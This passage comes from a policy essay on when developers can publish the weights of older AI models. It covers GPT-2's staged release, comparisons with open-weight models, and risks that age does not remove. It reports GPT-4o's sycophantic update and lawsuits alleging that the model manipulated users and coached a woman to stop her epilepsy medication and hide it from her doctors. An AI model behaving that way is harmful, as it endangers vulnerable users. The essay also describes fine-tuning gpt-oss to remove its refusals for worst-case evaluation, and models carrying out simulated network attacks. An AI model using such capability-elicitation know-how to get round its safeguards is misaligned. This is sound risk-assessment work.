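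Other defenders valued the staged release more as a precedent than as protection. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it was not very useful for a model this easy to replicate, but that later projects might see it as an option. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called it a useful experiment. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would eventually need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to set them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, liked the gradual release but questioned the fanfare.

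Clark's argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, since people can learn from a rehearsal. But in that case what they learn is about procedure, and it gives no reason to think the procedure kept anyone safe.

### How far the case carries over

GPT-2 proved weak by later standards. By 2024, anyone could train a model of its class from scratch for around $20, and much larger models were openly available (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). In the essay Willison was discussing, Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

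OpenAI also stopped seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. This shows that a developer's reasons for restricting a model can lapse along with its technical lead. The original fear may still have been justified, because a company can reorder its priorities for many reasons.

The participants still dispute what happened. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage objected to how a new OpenAI post on safety portrayed the launch of GPT-2. Brundage co-wrote both the February announcement and the May update.

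The lack of observed misuse does not show whether the delay was useful. It could mean that the delay worked, but also that GPT-2 was not worth misusing or that people misused it without anyone noticing. The closest thing to a comparison is the Brown copy, which was public at full size for about two months before OpenAI published its own model. OpenAI reported no misuse in that time, which suggests that the last part of the delay prevented little. But the comparison does not cover the first six months, when only OpenAI, its chosen partners and the groups that had trained a copy could use a full-size model.

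The method also needs some changes to work for an ageing model. OpenAI could release GPT-2 in stages by size because it had trained a family of models. A developer with a single old model, and no smaller versions of it, has to stage who gets access and how. *Staged release* explains that for hosted models the term now loosely means starting narrowly, for instance with fewer users or without fine-tuning, and fixing problems before widening access. A developer can reverse those steps. If the 774 million parameter version of GPT-2 had proved dangerous, OpenAI could have cancelled the next release but could not have recalled that version.

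*Staged release* also expresses doubt that releasing a model slowly matters much when the model is only slightly better than those already available and the developer tests and monitors it well. An overtaken model seems to meet these conditions, but only until the developer publishes the weights and can no longer monitor it.

There is no standard length for the stages. Solaiman, who worked on OpenAI's report about GPT-2, writes that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. Who judges the results may matter more than how long a stage lasts. OpenAI chose its own research partners, interpreted their findings and set the dates. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering findings without fear of losing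 it. Such a board could also ask the developer to state before each stage which findings would stop the next one. Without that commitment, OpenAI could treat both the extremist propaganda and the shortfall in detection as useful lessons and publish anyway.

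## Testing whether open models already match the old one

A developer who says that publishing an old model would add little risk has to identify a specific open-weight model that already does the same harmful work about as well, and that the people who might misuse the old model are able to run. The old model's age is only weak evidence that such a substitute exists.

### The comparison in five steps

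A sound comparison goes roughly like this:

1. Name one dangerous use and the kind of person who would attempt it.
2. Choose as comparator the open-weight model that is best at that use.
3. Bring both models to their best performance.
4. Compare them on tasks that resemble the use.
5. Check that the person named at the start could run the comparator.

The developer then repeats the steps for every other use that worries it.

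In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often describe the misuser vaguely, which makes their results hard to interpret. Zhang proposes describing each misuser by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would record this profile before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, so that they could not later choose a profile that gives a convenient result.

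Getting the best out of a model can mean removing refusals, supplying tools and using the settings the developer recommends. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, in mathematics and found that its scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.AI supplied. CAISI also ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.AI's published results to rule out setup mistakes (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Outside hosting services may run a model less well than its developer does, and *How far behind are open models* warns that this can make open models look weaker than they are.

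Testing the open model poorly makes the old model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may keep it closed for no good reason. It is worse to test the old model poorly, because the developer may underestimate the danger and release a model it cannot recall.

The developer should also decide in advance what counts as a match. A good rule is to set the largest gap the developer will tolerate, say 5 percentage points, and require enough tasks to rule out a bigger one. "No statistically significant difference" is a bad definition, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference, even when the models differ. Suppose the old model completes 12 of 20 tasks and the open model completes 8. The gap is 20 points, but with so few tasks it could easily be chance. If the models completed 120 and 80 of 200 tasks, the same gap would almost certainly be real.

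### The gpt-oss assessment

The best documented comparison of this kind involves gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests run on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before its release.

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this tests only the published version, which an attacker can retrain. They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

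They then trained gpt-oss as this attacker would. They trained it to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability, and trained it further to perform as well as possible in biology and computer attacks. They did not publish the altered models.

On Gryphon Free Response, a biology test that asks for long written answers, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. Testing only the release version would have suggested that the model had no ability in this area.

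Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

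| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how) | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (experiments that go wrong) | Worse | Significantly better |
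| Average of four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About level | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing |

The team tested cybersecurity skills with hacking contests and simulated networks. The retrained gpt-oss again scored below o3, which was well short of High. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights, partly because of these findings.

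The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models in the same way. They did try to estimate the effect of adding a browser to an open model by testing a Perplexity product apparently built on DeepSeek's R1. The tests with SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so DeepSeek's model was the only other open model in that comparison.

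Zhang finds the results less reassuring, reading them as showing that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best models were within five points of human experts. A model that adds little to what is already public can still be close to a level that would worry OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*, external experts reviewed the method. One of them was METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The review was narrow, because OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea (METR, 2025). OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations.

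METR considered six of its recommendations urgent and concluded that OpenAI had carried out five. It had also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore use the published scores to compare gpt-oss with other open models, but they cannot check how far gpt-oss was from OpenAI's thresholds. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account before publication.

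gpt-oss was a new model that OpenAI placed behind the frontier, not one it had held back until others caught up. The case therefore shows how to compare a model with its rivals, but not how the result changes as a model ages. The models available for comparison were changing quickly, though. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, Kimi K2 had been out for less than four weeks and Qwen3 Thinking for 11 days, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In June, OpenAI could have used only DeepSeek's model, which came out in late May.

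### Why a general index is not enough

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 (plausible range about 135 to 148), about level with Kimi K2 and below R1-0528 (142.2) and Qwen3 Thinking (145.8). But on TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three even before Wallace and colleagues retrained it. Someone relying on the index might have missed this and concluded that better open models already existed and that gpt-oss could add nothing. Even a more precise index score would not measure skill in biology.

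CAISI (2026) found a similar problem when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. CAISI uses a method from exam design that treats models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then scores ability on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

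The difference varies a lot between tests. On FrontierScience, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. On a set of hacking puzzles, DeepSeek scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the puzzles. The science result would badly mislead a developer worried about computer attacks, and the average would also understate the gap in hacking.

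The measured gap also depends on who chooses the benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months older, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which is about eight months older. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were not public. *How far behind are open models* also found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

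A general index can also understate how good an open model is at a particular use. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released only about four months earlier, in February 2026.

There is much less evidence for biology. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them than the American models did. But CAISI measured whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. A high score on general science questions doesn't show that an open model matches the old one either. The retrained gpt-oss, for example, did well on written biology questions but did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

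### How far open models trail

Published estimates of the lag use different measures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures skill in computer attacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates, including one for cybersecurity from October 2026.

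| Date in 2026 | Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | General ability | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| May | CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June | yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July | CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July | CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
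| July | AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Mozilla | Length of task | A trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Leading open models | About 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples, so an open model that lost in 94 per cent of them could count as a match.

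This rule is too lenient for deciding whether to publish weights. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI cautions that even such estimates may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not release all their best models. Unreleased models matter less to a developer asking about one old model, since it can test that model directly.

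In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Some tasks were suitable for a technical person with little knowledge of security, and some required more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a leading model from five months earlier.

In the other kind of test, models had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and had not led the field in cybersecurity when it came out. So on that network, DeepSeek's lag was longer than AISI's headline range.

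AISI gives less weight to the network results because there were only a few networks and they lacked the active defenders a real company might have. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns readers not to apply its findings to other fields.

Using a method it calls simplified, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling. This implies that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as open models can. Mozilla also found a faster doubling time of 3.9 months for open models. They would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued, but that is a long way to extrapolate.

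These estimates show no steady trend. In cybersecurity, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its July 2026 figure suggested the gap was closing. Epoch AI's October estimate of 6 to 7 months suggests the gap may have widened again, although the two organisations use different tests. AISI had warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

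Epoch AI has since carried out a more realistic test of an open model. On 29 October 2026, it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A developer could give its old model the same fixes and see whether it does better, which would be more informative than a score on hacking puzzles.

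### A comparator that few people can run

Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July 2026, was strong enough to compare plausibly with a closed model from early 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. On AISI's 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts.

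Kimi K3 would be a poor point of comparison for the strongest closed models of that summer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that those models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 28.5 of the network attack. They also gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. These results are preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of Kimi K3 limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run.

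Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. Digital Trends reported that its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even in a compressed format. The model uses only 104 billion of them at a time, which reduces computation, but the computer still needs quick access to all of them. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone takes 18 processors. At $25,000 each, the price Solaiman and colleagues used for their Llama example, the processors would cost $450,000, not including the servers and extra memory needed to run the model.

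Renting the equipment or using a hosting service avoids this cost, but Kimi K3 is still a poor substitute if someone wants to work alone and unobserved on a home computer. Smaller open models are easier to run but less capable. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below.

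The open model used for comparison only has to be about as easy to run as the old model, so its size matters mainly when the old model is much smaller. For example, the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion weights, roughly half as many as Qwen3 Thinking. Even where the two scored similarly, gpt-oss may have helped people whose equipment was too modest to run Qwen3 Thinking. This barrier will gradually weaken as models become cheaper to run, so the comparison needs repeating.

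### Dating a match for a model from March 2026

Suppose a developer released a closed model on 1 March 2026 that matched the best models in every field. The published lags give a rough idea of when open models should catch up with it.

| Field | Lag used | Expected match |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 to 8 months | 1 July to 1 November 2026 |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mid-July 2026 |
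| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | 1 July to 1 October 2026 |
| Biology | No current estimate; 8 months assumed | 1 November 2026 |

The developer should wait for the latest of these dates, because publishing the weights releases all of the model's abilities at once. It cannot release the model's cyber skills in October and withhold its biological knowledge until November, so on these figures the earliest date worth considering is 1 November 2026.

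The biology date is the least reliable. It assumes a lag of eight months, the longest in the earlier table, because nobody has published a current figure for biology. The gpt-oss assessment offers a rough check. On the tests with SecureBio, the retrained gpt-oss was about level with o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. But it did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own biology tests, so the lag on those was longer. The result is also more than a year old and comes from a single open model, retrained by OpenAI's own researchers.

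Biology matters a great deal for a model of this generation. Zhang notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. That doesn't mean the model could, but a developer with a similar model would need to compare it directly with a substitute in biology before relying on that substitute.

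The cyber date is better supported. By mid-June, GLM-5.2 already matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the simulated network. Kimi K3 got further on the same network in July. An open model could therefore plausibly match the March model by October, but AISI's older figure of a 6 to 10 month lag would move the latest date to 1 January 2027.

The developer may also need a later date if the old model is small enough to run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer graphics processors matched the frontier within a year or less. On that estimate, people with only a home computer might have to wait until 1 March 2027 for an equal substitute. The later date does not apply if the old model needs a large server, because publishing it would give these people little that they could run.

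The developer would use these dates to decide when to run the comparison, and the results to decide whether to publish the weights. A particular model's lag can differ from the average, and a model that was especially good at one dangerous task may keep its lead there for longer. If the November tests found a match in cybersecurity but not in biology, the developer would keep the weights closed and test again when a stronger open model came out.

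## Risks that age does not remove

If a developer finds that an open-weight model equals its old one, that result holds only for the day of the test. Published weights circulate for years, and people will build better tools for them and buy cheaper hardware to run them. An old model may also have had weak safeguards or private data in it from the start, and a stronger successor does not fix these problems.

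### Better tools for the same weights

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training. Some teach the model to use a web browser or a calculator. Others generate many answers and pick the best, or split a task into steps and give each step to a copy of the model.

These techniques were compared by their compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C does as well on a test with the technique as a model trained with a larger amount, C′, does without it. The gain is C′/C, so a gain of 5 means that the technique helps as much on that test as training with five times as much computing would.

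Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. In one case, GPT-3.5 beat its successor GPT-4 on a coding test because a program let it try many solutions, while GPT-4 had only a few examples to follow. This method took about 80 times as much computing per answer.

Those estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, had little confidence in any single figure, and did not know how far the gains would add up. Recent measurements compare harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and checks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on software-repair tasks. GPT-4o solved 23.2 per cent with one harness and 38.8 per cent with another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from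 33.6 to 53.6 per cent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, that range from 33 per cent when testers made little effort to get the best out of it to 62.2 per cent when they made a lot. These ranges show how much tooling matters, but not how quickly an old model improves, because the scores do not track a model over time.

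Weaker models seem to gain the most from better harnesses, so old models may not stay weak. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that a more elaborate harness added about 6 percentage points to the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max but only 2.67 points to that of the stronger Qwen3.7-Max.

Newer models can also build the tools that older models use. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, whose weights stayed fixed. The four tests covered what characters in a situation believed or wanted, and the models building the harnesses saw only 5 per cent of the questions. The best harness raised average accuracy from 49 to 91 per cent. Much of the improvement came from giving work to ordinary code, and one test could be solved largely by fixed rules, so the model's own reasoning improved less than the score suggests. Someone misusing the model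 would not care whether the model or the code did the work, but a real attack is unlikely to be as regular as a benchmark.

Better tools make an old model more dangerous, but they don't necessarily increase the danger that publishing it adds, because the same tools work on open-weight models that are already public. Suppose the old model completes 50 per cent of the tasks in some dangerous field and the best open-weight model completes 48 per cent. If new tools raise both scores by 20 points, the gap is still 2 points. Publication adds about as little risk as before, although both models may now exceed a fixed ceiling on absolute risk. The marginal risk rises only if the tools help the old model more than they help open-weight models.

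A reviewer can check for this by repeating the old tests with current tools. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever training methods, tools or agent abilities change materially. Because tools will keep improving after publication, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", applying protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose a developer regards 60 per cent on a test as dangerous and its old model scored 45 per cent in 2024. A 20-point gain, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on software repair, would take the model to 65 per cent. With a 20-point buffer, the developer would have applied protections from 40 per cent upwards. The right buffer for biology could be quite different, since nobody knows whether gains in coding carry over.

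### Cheaper hardware

As hardware gets cheaper, more people can run the same weights. But most published figures overstate how fast this happens, because they measure the cost of reaching a given level of performance rather than the cost of running a particular model.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls about five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Part of the fall comes from better hardware and competition between hosts, which also help someone running old weights. Another part comes from newer models that need less computation for the same result, which doesn't help someone who keeps using the old model.

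Epoch AI's finding that models run on home computers catch up with the frontier within a year has the same limitation. The models that caught up ran on a single gaming processor costing less than $2,500, but they were new, small models, not the old frontier ones. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, came out seven months after GPT-4o and has only 14 billion weights. It scored 57.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 49 per cent for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o still led on MMLU-Pro, a broader test, by 74 per cent to 71. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

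Falling hardware prices alone can still make a model much more affordable over several years. The eight processors needed for Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000 at the price used earlier. If the cost of equivalent hardware halved every year, which is only an assumption, the same model would need $25,000 of processors after three years and $6,250 after five. By then, keen hobbyists could afford them, as well as companies and universities.

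Cheap computing also allows more attempts at each problem. Davidson and colleagues describe a coding model with 300 million weights that generated a million candidate solutions per problem and beat a model with 9 billion weights that generated a thousand. This works best when a wrong answer is easy to spot, as it often is with code.

By the time a hobbyist can run an old model, a newer small one will probably be just as good at most things, so publishing the old model adds little to what the hobbyist can do. The exception is an old model with a dangerous skill that small models still lack. A reviewer should estimate what it costs to run the old model now and in two or three years, work out who could pay that, and test whether the best small model those people could run instead has the same skill.

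### Weaker safeguards and the record of GPT-4o

Developers improve their safeguards as they learn how models go wrong, but older models may not get those improvements. A company may therefore have good reason to tighten hosted access to a model as it ages, even if its capabilities no longer worry anyone.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

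OpenAI was able to begin restoring an earlier version on 28 April because it hosted the model. If it had published the weights of the faulty version, people could have kept using and building on them. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications share an open-weight model, they can all inherit its flaws.

Concerns about GPT-4o continued after the rollback. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that in September 2025 users noticed ChatGPT answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model, even though they had chosen GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. In November, according to the article, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations.

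Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports on a more recent lawsuit, filed on 27 October 2026 by the parents of a 31-year-old woman. They allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and eventually stop her epilepsy medication, and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. She died in February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention.

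These are allegations, and OpenAI has contested at least one similar case. It denied responsibility for the suicide of a 16-year-old and blamed misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how dangerous GPT-4o was, since a popular product will attract more of them. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated and their complaints share long identical passages. Those cases are also about ChatGPT in general rather than GPT-4o in particular.

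OpenAI's claim that newer models do better is not a measurement either, and the company has an interest in presenting the problem as largely fixed. But if the claim is true, it is a reason to restrict the older model. Campaigners for publishing GPT-4o's weights argue that OpenAI rated the model low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy in 2024, but none of those ratings covers the harms alleged in the lawsuits.

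Weak safeguards matter less for determined attackers, who can strip even strong safeguards from downloaded weights, than for ordinary people who use the model unmodified and may be harmed by its answers. People assessing marginal risk can easily miss this harm, because the six-step method of Kapoor and colleagues covers only deliberate misuse.

A reviewer should run the latest safety tests on both the old model and its successor. The tests need to include long conversations, since a model can handle a single alarming message well and still reinforce a user's delusions over several weeks. If the old model does much worse, the developer could close public chat or redirect sensitive conversations, while letting researchers keep using the model through the API.

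Dangerous knowledge is hard to remove from an old model before publishing it. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned, but the developer has to do this before training. Methods for making a finished model forget something tend to hide the knowledge without removing it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A model trained before its developer adopted filtering therefore remains harder to make safe, however old it is.

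### Memorised text and design secrets

Models can memorise parts of their training data word for word, and people who hold the weights can search for those passages without the limits and filters of a hosted service. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered memorised passages from GPT-2. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked likely to be memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some of those 604 included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

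Newer and larger models can memorise long stretches of a book. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the first Harry Potter novel. They gave the model a short passage and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. For about 42 per cent of the book, the probability was at least one half. To reach one half over 50 tokens, the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5). Even the largest models had not memorised most books.

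Loosening access to an older model may expose private messages or copyrighted text that it memorized in training, even if a comparable open-weight model is already available. The open-weight model may be just as good at chemistry or hacking, but it will not contain the same private messages unless it was trained on the same data. This risk declines only a little with age, because a phone number may go out of date, but a medical history stays private and copyright lasts for decades.

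The developer can test whether a model leaks its training data better than outsiders can, because it knows what the data contains. It should check the most sensitive material first, such as customers' conversations. It should judge the results by what leaked as well as how much, because one patient's record could matter more than a thousand copies of a standard software licence.

Weights also reveal design choices that a company may want to keep secret, such as the number and size of a model's layers. One campaigner for GPT-4o compared publishing only the weights to serving a dish without the recipe, according to 量子位, but a skilled engineer can learn a lot about a model's design from its weights. These secrets usually lose value as rivals catch up, unless the developer still uses the same design in its current products. The reviewer should ask which parts of the design are still in use and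 record exposing them as a commercial cost, so that the developer cannot present it as a danger to the public.

Old weights can also help people attack closely related current models, so a reviewer should ask how much the old model has in common with those still in service.

### The value of waiting

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish the weights later, but one that has published them cannot withdraw them if it discovers a new risk. Waiting therefore has some value even when publication looks safe, though it also has drawbacks.

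Suppose delaying publication for six months would reduce its benefits by 2 units. The delay has a 3 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that would have caused 100 units of harm, after subtracting the benefits of publication, and the developer would then keep the weights closed. The delay therefore avoids an expected 0.03 × 100 = 3 units of harm and loses 2 units of benefit, so waiting is better by 1 unit.

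More generally, waiting is better when p × H > C, where p is the chance of finding the flaw, H is the harm that finding it would avoid, and C is the loss caused by the delay. In this example, waiting becomes the worse choice if p falls below 2 per cent, H falls below about 67 units, or C rises above 3 units.

| What changes | Expected harm avoided by waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
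| Nothing | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| The chance of finding the flaw is 1 per cent | 1 | 2 | Go ahead |
| The flaw would cause 50 units of harm | 1.5 | 2 | Go ahead |
| The delay costs 4 units | 3 | 4 | Go ahead |
| Existing open models would cause 90 per cent of the harm anyway | 0.3 | 2 | Go ahead |
| The developer widens hosted access instead, and could prevent 90 per cent of the harm by withdrawing it | 0.3 | 2 | Go ahead |

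The hosted access example shows why it matters that publication is irreversible. The flaw is equally likely and serious, but the developer gains much less by waiting because it can respond after discovering the flaw.

This reasoning does not justify waiting forever. Suppose the 3 per cent came from a 6 per cent chance that the flaw exists and an even chance that six months of testing would find it. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 0.03/0.97, or about 3.1 per cent. Another six months of equally good tests would then have about a 1.5 per cent chance of finding it. A second delay would avoid about 1.5 units of expected harm but still give up 2 units of benefit. The developer should therefore stop waiting, and publish if the benefits outweigh the roughly 3 units of expected harm that remain.

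The calculation also assumes that somebody uses the delay to look for flaws. If the weights sit untested on a server for six months, p is close to zero and the delay achieves almost nothing, unless defences improve or an equal open-weight model appears in the meantime.

People who favour openness reply that delay can itself cause harm. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can adapt open-weight models to their own systems and respond faster with them, so a delay may leave some attacks unanswered. Cohen made a similar complaint about GPT-2. Some of the lost benefit is permanent, because a model that would help a small company this year may be obsolete the next. Outsiders bear most of these losses, so a developer that decides alone will probably underestimate C.

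The reply is good when the old model would offer defenders something they can't already get. For most overtaken models, defenders can use something better, which keeps C low. But when C is low because an equally capable open-weight model already exists, H is usually low too. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw from a 3 per cent chance, so a developer should not put much weight on a narrow result like the one in the example. It is more useful for the developer to state what it would test during the delay and what finding would change its decision, because without such a test it has little reason to wait.

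## Steps short of open weights, and what happens to retired models

A developer that is not ready to publish an old model's weights can keep running the model for everyone, run it only for people who ask, or switch it off and store the weights. If it publishes the weights, it can attach a licence that permits only research.

| Option | Continuing cost to the developer | What researchers can do | Can the developer reverse it? |
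|---|---|---|---|
| Continued hosting | High, because computers must stay ready for each model | Repeat old experiments and run new tests, without seeing the weights | Yes |
| Access on request | Lower, if users can wait | The same, once the developer approves them | Yes |
| Access for vetted researchers | Computing, plus staff time for checks | The same, and perhaps fine-tuning or study of the model's inner workings on the developer's servers | Yes |
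| Storage without access | Very low | Nothing for now | Yes, unless the developer deletes the file |
| Weights under a research licence | Almost none | Run, inspect and alter the model | No |
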